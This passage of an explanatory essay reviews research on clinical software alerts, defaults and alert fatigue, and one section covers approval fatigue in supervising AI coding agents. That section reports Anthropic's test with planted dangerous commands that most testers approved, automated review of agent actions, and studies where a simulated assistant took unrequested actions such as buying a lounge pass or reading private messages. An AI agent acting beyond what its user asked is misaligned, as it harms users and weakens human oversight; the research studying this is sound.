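Doctors overrode the kidney-disease alert from the first section about 60% of the time, even though its recommended orders were already ticked. Part of the reason is that pre-selection saved only the ticking, and no order took effect until the doctor accepted and signed it. Doctors placed the order for the blood test in 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so only about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test.

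Pre-ticking a box also could not supply information the doctor was waiting for. The most common reason for overriding, given in 22.7% of all firings, was that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement. The alert sometimes appeared before the doctor had met the patient. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". The override rate somewhat overstates doctors' resistance because, as Samal and colleagues explain, a doctor could place an order and select an override reason in the same alert, and the data did not show how often this happened.

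The alert seems to have influenced treatment despite all the overrides. Patients received a recommended action in 49.9% of cases when their doctor could see the alert and 34.6% when the software ran silently. Some doctors presumably overrode it, took another reading and then ordered the drug in the usual way. According to the trial's main report, published in 2024, systolic blood pressure fell by an average of 14.6 points in the alert group and 11.7 in the other. The fall in both groups is unsurprising, since patients entered the trial because of high readings. We can't tell how much the ticked boxes contributed, because the trial compared the whole alert with no alert.

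The boxes may also have done some harm. In four cases a doctor appears to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

Doctors may override a pre-selected answer because of what they already know about a patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert at Sanford Health, a US health system. The alert appears when a doctor orders ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for someone whose genes slow the drug's breakdown, and its pre-selected response is to remove the order.

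Doctors followed this alert 96.1% of the time when the patient had no earlier prescription for these drugs, 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off after looking at the data, which may exaggerate the contrast. The pre-selected answer was the same in all three groups. If a patient was already taking ibuprofen, the doctor may have treated the existing prescription as the reference point, or may have known that the patient tolerated the drug well. Known tolerance would be a good reason to override the alert, but the records don't show which explanation is right.

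### Asking without pre-selecting

Under active choice, the system requires an answer but pre-selects nothing. The pump screen with two plain buttons would be an example if the planner had to click one before moving on.

Wang and Groene describe several tests at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, software prompted doctors to "accept" or "cancel" an order for a cancer screening test when a patient was due for it. Compared with clinics that had no prompt, orders rose by 11.8 percentage points for colonoscopies and 12.4 for mammograms. A similar prompt raised orders for flu vaccines by 6.6 points. These are increases in orders, and a patient may not turn up for a colonoscopy that the doctor has ordered.

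A randomised trial with 96 primary care doctors had less encouraging results. Doctors received emails linking to a list of their patients who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had to choose whether to prescribe it to each one. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.8 to 13.1). When the emails also compared doctors' prescribing with their colleagues', the increase was 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5). The emails may have had less effect than the prompts because they reached doctors outside the patient's visit.

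In the screening prompt, "accept" and "cancel" each took a click, so saved effort is unlikely to explain the extra orders. The prompt probably worked as a reminder. Without it, a doctor who forgot about the colonoscopy would not order one, so usual care was also a default, although nobody had designed it as one.

None of these tests compared active choice with a pre-selected order, and Jachimowicz and colleagues left such comparisons out of their meta-analysis, so the case for either has to rest on the kind of decision. A default suits generic drugs, where one answer is right for nearly everyone and the occasional exception is easy to recognise. Active choice makes more sense when the right answer differs between patients and the doctor has information the software lacks, though it interrupts the doctor every time.

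### When the pre-selected answer comes from a machine

A pre-filled recommendation can influence people through all three mechanisms, because changing it takes effort, the organisation seems to endorse it, and people see it before forming a view. But the generic-drug setting was the same for every patient, whereas the recommendation to replace the pump at station 14 depends on that pump's readings. Because it gives information about the case, a sensible planner should take it into account even when both answers take equal effort to choose.

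Suppose the planner's own evidence suggests a 40% chance that the pump is failing. The software, using separate evidence, recommends replacement for 80% of failing pumps and 20% of healthy ones. A recommendation is four times as likely for a failing pump as for a healthy one, so it raises the odds of failure from 2:3 to 8:3 and the probability to 73%. If replacing a healthy pump is as bad as leaving a failing one in place, the planner is right to leave the pump alone before seeing the recommendation and to replace it afterwards.

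Comparing people who see a recommendation with people who see none would mix this change of mind with any effect of the default. To isolate the default, researchers have to show everyone the same recommendation and pre-select it for only some of them. As with the text box, they also need to know which recommendations were wrong.

The planner's exceptions are also harder to learn. A doctor can find out once which patients need a branded drug and tick the box for them from then on, but the planner's software may be right about station 14 in March and wrong in April, after someone forgets to reset a sensor.

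Pre-selection can also make the software look more certain than it is. If the company pre-selects Accept for every recommendation, the selection adds no information about station 14 beyond the recommendation. A planner who takes it as a further sign of confidence is counting the same evidence twice. If the company pre-selects Accept only where the software's evidence is strong, a planner who knows this rule has good reason to give those recommendations more weight.

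## Repeated prompts: alert fatigue and approval fatigue

The planner at the water company may look closely at the first few recommendations of the day, but by the sixtieth, if nearly all the others were sound, clicking Accept can become automatic. In hospitals, many alerts warn against something a doctor has already decided to do, so the automatic response is usually to dismiss them.

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention to alerts after they have seen many irrelevant or repeated ones. Approval fatigue is the same decline in someone who keeps approving requests, such as a programmer supervising an AI agent. In both cases, people get into the habit of giving the answer that takes the least effort.

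Skipping alerts can be a sensible way to save time when few of them are useful. Suppose a doctor needs ten seconds to read an alert properly. If one alert in 20 gives a good reason to change an order, the doctor reads for about three minutes per useful alert. If only one in 500 does, that rises to about 83 minutes. But a doctor who has dismissed hundreds of alerts may stop noticing what they are about, and so dismiss a rare important one too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism that false alarms can produce.

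### An alert from trigger to log entry

Rules determine when decision-support software shows an alert. At Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, one rule triggers a pop-up when a doctor admits a patient whose list of home medicines still needs verifying. The pop-up asks the doctor to review the list, and the doctor can act on it or dismiss it. The log records a dismissal as an alert with no action taken, along with the user's role, the hospital and the department. Analysts can then calculate the override rate by dividing the number of alerts that users did not accept or acknowledge by the number they saw.

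*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pop-up alert appeared 303,166 times in the first half of 2023. Users took no action 299,523 times, an override rate of 99%.

Doctors and pharmacists share the job of checking the list, and the pop-up appears when a doctor gets to the list before the pharmacist has finished. A doctor who dismisses it and waits for the pharmacist has done nothing wrong, but the log still records an override. The log alone can therefore make it look as if the staff had stopped reading the pop-ups.

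The acceptance rate also depends on which alerts the analyst counts. In 2020, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee accepted 9.1% of the alerts that interrupted them but 1.5% of all alerts, according to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022). Fewer than one alert in ten interrupted anyone, and clinicians can leave the rest on the screen without answering them.

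### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug interactions. The average override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The earlier review by Poly and colleagues, which covered more kinds of alert, found a similarly wide range.

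Estimates of how many overrides were mistakes vary widely in both reviews. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, reviewers judged from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. In the review by Poly and colleagues, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction overrides and from 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy overrides. Reviewers typically compared the patient's chart with published guidelines, and those working on the same study agreed closely. But each research team wrote its own criteria, which may explain part of the difference between studies.

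Alerts with similar override rates can need different treatment. In a study of outpatient prescribing included in the Poly review, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-function alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The hospital could probably remove many of the allergy alerts safely, while ignoring the kidney alerts may have harmed patients. All five studies in the review that examined drug-related harm linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

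Even for a single type of alert, the override rate, like a count of the planner's rejections, doesn't measure whether the rejections were right. If 10 of every 100 alerts matter, a doctor who follows exactly those 10 and a doctor who follows 10 at random both have an override rate of 90%.

Researchers have rarely measured fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition that could be used to detect alert fatigue. They found only one, and it relied on the number of alerts, which doesn't measure how people responded to them. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

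Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, they may have stopped telling the alerts apart. If they wrongly override one type in particular, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert's explanation may be poor. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Asking staff how tired they feel might not show whether they have alert fatigue, since some of those interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

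### When the alert is the problem

In an analysis by Al Wahsh and colleagues at Mayo, which excluded drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had been causing overrides at a steady rate, and a panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff discussed why. The table shows four of these alerts.

| Alert | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
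|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 99% | Appears if the doctor starts before the pharmacist has finished |
| Suicidal thoughts | 98% | Responds to a diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list, and offers the nurse no action to take |
| Incomplete transfusion record | 96% | Asks for documentation that staff cannot complete during the visit |
| Early screening for discharge | 86% | Interrupts nurses because compliance rules require it |

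More attentive staff would not have fixed any of these. Even with all 11 corrected, a large problem would have remained, because users overrode about 75% of the other alerts.

Overrides can also rise without any change in the software. In April 2023, overrides jumped for an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Technical staff found no error in the alert's rule and no recent change to it. Interviews pointed to several causes outside the software, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

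### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Under the first, cognitive overload, clinicians receive too much information and have too little time to pick out the alerts that matter. Under the second, desensitisation, alerts lose their effect as people get used to them. A hospital should cut useless alerts or simplify the work if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

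The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

If the overload explanation is right, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer of them. The researchers could not read more than a million alerts to judge which were informative, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient within a year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

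The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. These reductions are relative, so if a clinician would otherwise accept 20% of reminders, one more per visit corresponds to accepting 14%, and a five-point increase in repeats to accepting 18%. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decrease.

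Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance started high and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and a randomised study they cite did find a decline. In that study, which used alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial, doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

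When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who had a good reason to override an alert will often have the same reason when it returns, so repeated overrides are not necessarily habit.

The study compares clinicians with one another, so it can't show that an extra reminder makes a particular clinician accept fewer. Clinicians who get more reminders may have patients for whom the advice is less suitable. Overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many drugs, explains this. Repeats are still a good place to start cutting, because a doctor learns little from seeing the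 same warning a fifth time.

### What pruning achieved

In 2020 Vanderbilt asked clinicians to help reduce its alerts through a programme called Clickbusters. The 24 participants, who included doctors, nurses and pharmacists, chose alerts to review over two rounds of about three months each. They checked each alert's rule, its acceptance figures and the clinical evidence, then proposed to keep, change or remove it. The highest scorers won gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. Clinicians elsewhere seem to want this kind of role. Those interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer alerts and a say in how hospitals maintain and retire them.

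The participants reviewed 84 of Vanderbilt's 419 alerts. They left 32 alone, changed 42 and had 10 switched off. One change replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading in the patient's chart. McCoy and colleagues estimate that the programme cut the number of alerts shown by 71,227 a week, or about 15%, after allowing for other changes during the year such as the pandemic. A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the weekly reduction.

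At least 28,000 of the 71,227 alerts removed must have been notices that clinicians could already ignore without a click, because only 42,982 alerts a week were interruptive before the programme began. The medical center's news report, VUMC (2022), wrongly describes all 71,227 as interruptive.

A later Vanderbilt project, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used machine learning to suggest narrower rules. The suggestions that experts approved could have cut alerts by 9.3%, although human reviewers had already thought of some of them.

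These results are counts of alerts, and fewer alerts don't necessarily lead to more attention to the rest. A lower override rate doesn't prove that attention improved either. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. A fall of that size can happen without any change in behaviour. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those 930, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To show that attention improved, researchers would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the others were removed.

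### When approving is the easy answer

An AI coding agent writes and runs software for a programmer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask the programmer for permission before running a command or changing a file. The work continues if the programmer approves, but refusing holds it up, and the programmer may have to explain what the agent should do instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

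Neither figure proves that users were inattentive. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful programmer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. Users probably see far fewer plans than permission prompts, so repetition may explain some of the difference. But a plan also contains many choices a user might want to change, and changing them before work starts wastes little effort.

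An experiment with planted commands provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The planted command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

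Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Unless the timing of that prompt was random, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. In the earlier model's terms, they felt only a small share of any loss, which gave them less reason to check. Programmers whose own files are at risk might refuse dangerous commands more often.

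Anthropic used these data to justify changing the default. From 14 August 2026, automated review replaced most permission prompts in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In the experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different settings for different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

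Many users had already found the frequent prompts too much trouble. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which left those users without the protection the prompts were meant to provide.

### What people say about approving, and what they approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about their use of AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then the requests became familiar: "So after that, I stopped caring." The researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful, since people may not notice or admit it.

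In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They may overestimate how well this works, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a command chosen to look dangerous.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference. Someone who clicks Allow forty times in an afternoon may be tired or late for a deadline. Software that learned from those clicks could start granting permissions the user never properly considered.

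Setting rules in advance might avoid the repetition. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

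One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only ten prompts, including all seven for the unrequested actions, because an AI model had allowed the other actions without a prompt. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The first group, who judged every action, approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones, and the second group approved 46.1%. The third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. Their overall rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's (confidence interval 8 to 32), even though they saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18.

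Fewer prompts did not lead to closer scrutiny here, but fatigue may have had little chance to develop, since even the group that judged every action spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions. The three designs also differed in more than the number of prompts, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules. Approving an unrequested action is also not always a mistake. All 31 people whose rules triggered a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many real travellers might welcome the call.

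People who judged every action in Yan's experiment refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The tasks were very different, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. Another likely reason for the gap is that Yan's prompts deserved a second look more often. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions did, so reading the prompts was soon useful. One of Anthropic's testers might approve fifty harmless commands before reaching a dangerous one.

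## Making an override harder: forced responses, hard stops and visible reasons

When doctors dismiss most of a hospital's warnings, the hospital can show fewer of them, as Vanderbilt did, or make each one harder to dismiss. It can require a response before the doctor continues, block the order outright, or let the doctor proceed but display the reason for the override where colleagues will read it.

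In most trials of these methods, overriding the alert means prescribing a drug, so a doctor who finds overriding too much trouble leaves the patient without the drug, at least for a while.

### An alert that insists on an answer

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen makes dangerous bleeding more likely. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested two alerts against this combination. They randomly assigned 1,963 hospital clinicians to either the ordering system's standard message, which needed no reply, or a customised alert that required one. The customised alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced on the website Syfrah (2009).

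The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not order the drug again. That happened after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 standard ones (28%), so requiring an answer did not help. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Even at the favourable end of that range, desirable responses would have risen only from 28% to about 35%.

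Fatigue with this particular alert is an unlikely explanation. The two versions appeared 1,024 times in sixteen months, so more than 900 of the clinicians never saw either. Clinicians may still have been tired of alerts in general. A few seconds of extra effort also changes a decision only when the person was already close to deciding differently. A doctor who has chosen ibuprofen because nothing else controls the patient's pain will give that reason and carry on, and a doctor who hasn't read the alert can give any reason.

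### Sorting warnings by severity

A hospital can make only its most serious warnings harder to override, an approach known as tiering. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. One displayed its alerts without regard to severity, while the other varied the display and used a hard stop for the most severe interactions.

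The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from one year. Clinicians complied with 29% of them at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%.

Hard stops gave clinicians no choice, so the 100% compliance isn't evidence of better judgement. Moderately severe alerts are a more useful comparison because they were not hard stops at either hospital, and compliance was still 29% at the tiered hospital against 10% at the other. Clinicians at the tiered hospital may have paid more attention to a warning when they could see from its appearance how serious it was. But Paterno and colleagues retrospectively compared two existing hospitals, and differences between the hospitals' doctors or patients could explain some of the gap.

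Even without tiers, clinicians accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent from the content alone. They still overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts.

### Blocking the order

In August 2006, the month the painkiller trial began, many of the same researchers started testing a much stronger alert. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause severe bleeding in people taking warfarin. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, describe the trial, which included 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. Some got a nearly hard-stop alert, while the others worked as usual.

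This time the effect was large. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) with the new alert and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of reordering with the alert were about an eighth of those in the control group. Clinicians still reordered the drug in the other 83 cases with the alert.

The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The hospitals then abandoned the alert.

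If clinicians in the alert group had behaved like those in the control group, they would have given the desired response about 26 times out of 194. The alert therefore changed about 85 orders, and the researchers found four harmful delays among them, or about one in 21. Even if the other 81 changes were all for the better, the alert would do more harm than good if the average delay was more than about 20 times as harmful as letting one risky combination through. That is possible, because many patients who take both drugs will never have a serious bleed, while a patient with a severe infection may deteriorate within hours.

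The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays, because a doctor giving up on an urgent antibiotic for ten minutes counted as a desired response. The researchers discovered the delays only because they also looked at what happened to patients.

A doctor with a strong reason can override a soft stop, so the orders it prevents are more likely to be those the doctor had doubts about. A hard stop also blocks orders the doctor is certain about, and some of those orders will be right.

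### Reasons that colleagues can read

The antibiotic alert designed by Persell and colleagues always lets the doctor go ahead. It first shows a short summary of the guideline for the patient's diagnosis, then prompts a doctor who still wants to prescribe to tick a box and type a reason. There is no list of ready-made reasons.

The alert also warns the doctor that other clinicians can see the reason in the patient's record, and that leaving the box empty will add a note there saying no justification was given. Cancelling the order adds no such note. The software does not show the alert for patients with certain other illnesses, because the guideline may not apply to them.

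So the typing is optional, and a doctor in a hurry can get past the screen with a tick, but the doctor has to leave either a reason or an admission that there wasn't one. Although this may take no more effort than the painkiller alert, overriding also harms the doctor's reputation.

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested the alert for 18 months in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to receive any combination of three interventions, or none. The first was the accountable justification alert. The second, suggested alternatives, made compliance easier by listing other treatments for the symptoms and offering leaflets to print for the patient. The third, peer comparison, was a regular email telling doctors how their prescribing compared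 with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The table shows the share of visits at which doctors prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that didn't require one. The last column is the fall in each intervention group minus the fall in the control practices.

| Intervention | Start | Month 18 | Extra change compared with controls (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
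| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the accountable justification group, but it also fell by 11 points in the control group. A clinic that compared its figures from before and after installing the alert would have credited it with more than twice its real effect. Doctors in the control practices had also volunteered for a study of antibiotic prescribing and received training on the guidelines, which may explain part of their improvement.

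The result for suggested alternatives was weaker, and its interval just includes zero. But the two intervals overlap a great deal, so this doesn't show that making overrides harder works better than making compliance easier.

There was one sign of possible harm. In practices that received both accountable justification and peer comparison, 1.41% of patients who went without an antibiotic came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.43% in control practices. None of the other combinations differed significantly from the controls. With seven combinations to compare, one may differ by chance, and a return visit isn't necessarily a serious harm. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the two kinds of social pressure together made doctors too reluctant to prescribe.

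### The pilot and the rebound

A smaller trial of the same three interventions found no benefit from accountable justification. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports this pilot with 28 clinicians at one large clinic in Chicago. Unnecessary antibiotic prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% overall, ending at 4.7% among the 14 clinicians who had the justification alert and 5.9% among the 14 who did not. After adjusting for each clinician's earlier prescribing and the other interventions, the odds ratio was 0.98, or almost no effect, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

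Among ten doctors at the clinic who had not joined the trial, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Taking part seems to have mattered far more than which screens a clinician saw. Participants had completed a training module, received up to $300 a month and knew that researchers were examining their prescriptions. Persell and colleagues suggest that being observed made everyone more careful, and that the rate was then too low to fall much further.

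That explanation fits the intent of accountable justification, whose designers expected it to work partly by making doctors feel watched. If all 28 clinicians already felt watched, telling half of them that colleagues could read their reasons may have added little.

Later results from the 47 practices are consistent with this. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the follow-up study, gives the rates for the 12 months after the interventions ended. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the accountable justification group, while it continued to fall among controls, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

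The peer comparison group's rate also rose, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but it stayed significantly below that of the controls. The researchers suggest that doctors may have noticed quickly when the prompts vanished from their screens, whereas the emails had never been part of the ordering process. They also suggest that the emails may have led doctors to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. The alert did not create a lasting habit, so a clinic probably has to leave it on to maintain its benefit.

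Later research on older patients had more mixed results. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) tested alerts in 60 practices that pointed out the harms of unnecessary care and appealed to doctors' concern for their reputation. HealthDay's *Clinician Decision Support Can Reduce Unspecified Testing in Primary Care* (2024) reports that, compared with education alone, the alerts reduced prostate cancer blood tests, urine tests without a specific reason and overtreatment of diabetes.

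Twelve months after the alerts stopped, their effect had lasted for urine tests but not for prostate tests, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Perhaps doctors had accepted that the urine tests were pointless, while patients kept asking for the prostate test.

### A review that found no clear gain

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) examined 39 articles on medication alerts and did not find higher acceptance rates for alerts that require a reason for an override, which suggests that requiring one does not work in general. It also found no clear gain from tiered alerts or from alerts with a shortcut, such as a button to reduce the dose.

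Sending the alert to someone other than the doctor was the only change that seemed to help. In several hospitals, the software alerted a pharmacist, who decided whether to raise the matter with the doctor. Hussain and colleagues compared pop-ups that interrupted the prescriber with all the alternatives, most of which relied on pharmacists. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice that came in other ways.

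Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and deliver the rest more politely than a pop-up in red capitals. Doctors may also find it harder to dismiss a colleague than a pop-up. If so, the pharmacist's call resembles the visible reason in the antibiotic trial, since in both cases another person can know about the override.

The review is weak evidence that required reasons don't work. It compares acceptance rates across hospitals that use different alerts, and a hospital may require reasons for the alerts its doctors tend to ignore. It also excludes hard stops because they restrict what a prescriber can do.

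The studies measured acceptance in different ways. Some counted clicks inside the pop-up, while others searched the patient's chart for a later change to the order. Three studies used both methods, which gave acceptance rates of 26% and 41% in one, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. The chart method includes cases where a doctor dismisses the alert and then lowers the dose, but it also includes changes the doctor would have made without any alert. Differences this large could easily hide a modest benefit from requiring a reason.

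### Why the results differ

Visibility to colleagues could explain why the antibiotic alert worked when the painkiller alert did not. The peer comparison emails support this idea, because they added no effort to prescribing yet reduced unnecessary antibiotics by nearly as much as the alert did. Comparison emails also reduced opioid prescribing, compared with a guideline alone, in a trial with 22,616 patients who had short-term pain (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*). *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, likewise found that accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotics for children more consistently than digital tools alone.

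None of this isolates the effect of making reasons visible to colleagues, because the antibiotic alert also reminded doctors of the guideline, interrupted them and made not prescribing the default option. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give two groups the same text box and tell only one group that colleagues could read the answers.

The accuracy of the alerts may matter as much. The antibiotic alert appeared only after the doctor entered a diagnosis that doesn't call for antibiotics, and it didn't appear for patients whose other illnesses might justify prescribing them. The painkiller alert responded to a combination of drugs that is risky on average but may be acceptable for a particular patient. Strom and colleagues counted every repeated order as undesirable, so some of the overrides their alert failed to prevent may have been sound.

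The trials also differ in how far doctors already agreed with the advice. Doctors generally know that antibiotics don't cure colds, but Persell and colleagues designed their interventions on the assumption that many prescribe them anyway, often because they feel pressure from the patient. "The patient wanted it" is embarrassing to write in a record that other doctors will read, so a doctor with no better reason may cancel the order. A doctor who has weighed the risk of bleeding against a patient's pain can write that down without embarrassment, so having to give a reason is unlikely to change their mind.

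On this account, requiring a visible reason mainly deters people who have no reason they would be willing to defend. The requirement is therefore useful where people usually override out of habit or pressure. It would do little where doctors sincerely disagree with the software, and it could do harm where they are right but find their reason hard to put into words.

The same fall in overrides can therefore be good or bad for patients. Suppose two hospitals each start requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert, and doctors at both then cancel 40 more of every 100 orders that trigger it. Both hospitals would report that overrides had fallen by 40 percentage points. At the first hospital, the alert was right about 38 of those 40 orders, so two patients miss a drug they needed. At the second, it was right about only 24, so 16 patients miss a drug they needed.

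Reviewing the remaining overrides would not reveal the difference, because the harm is among the orders that doctors cancelled. To look for such harm in the Chicago pilot, a doctor read the records of 18 patients who had gone without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial infection. The doctor didn't know which intervention each clinician had received. In eight cases, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

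## What people write in the reason box and how the record is used

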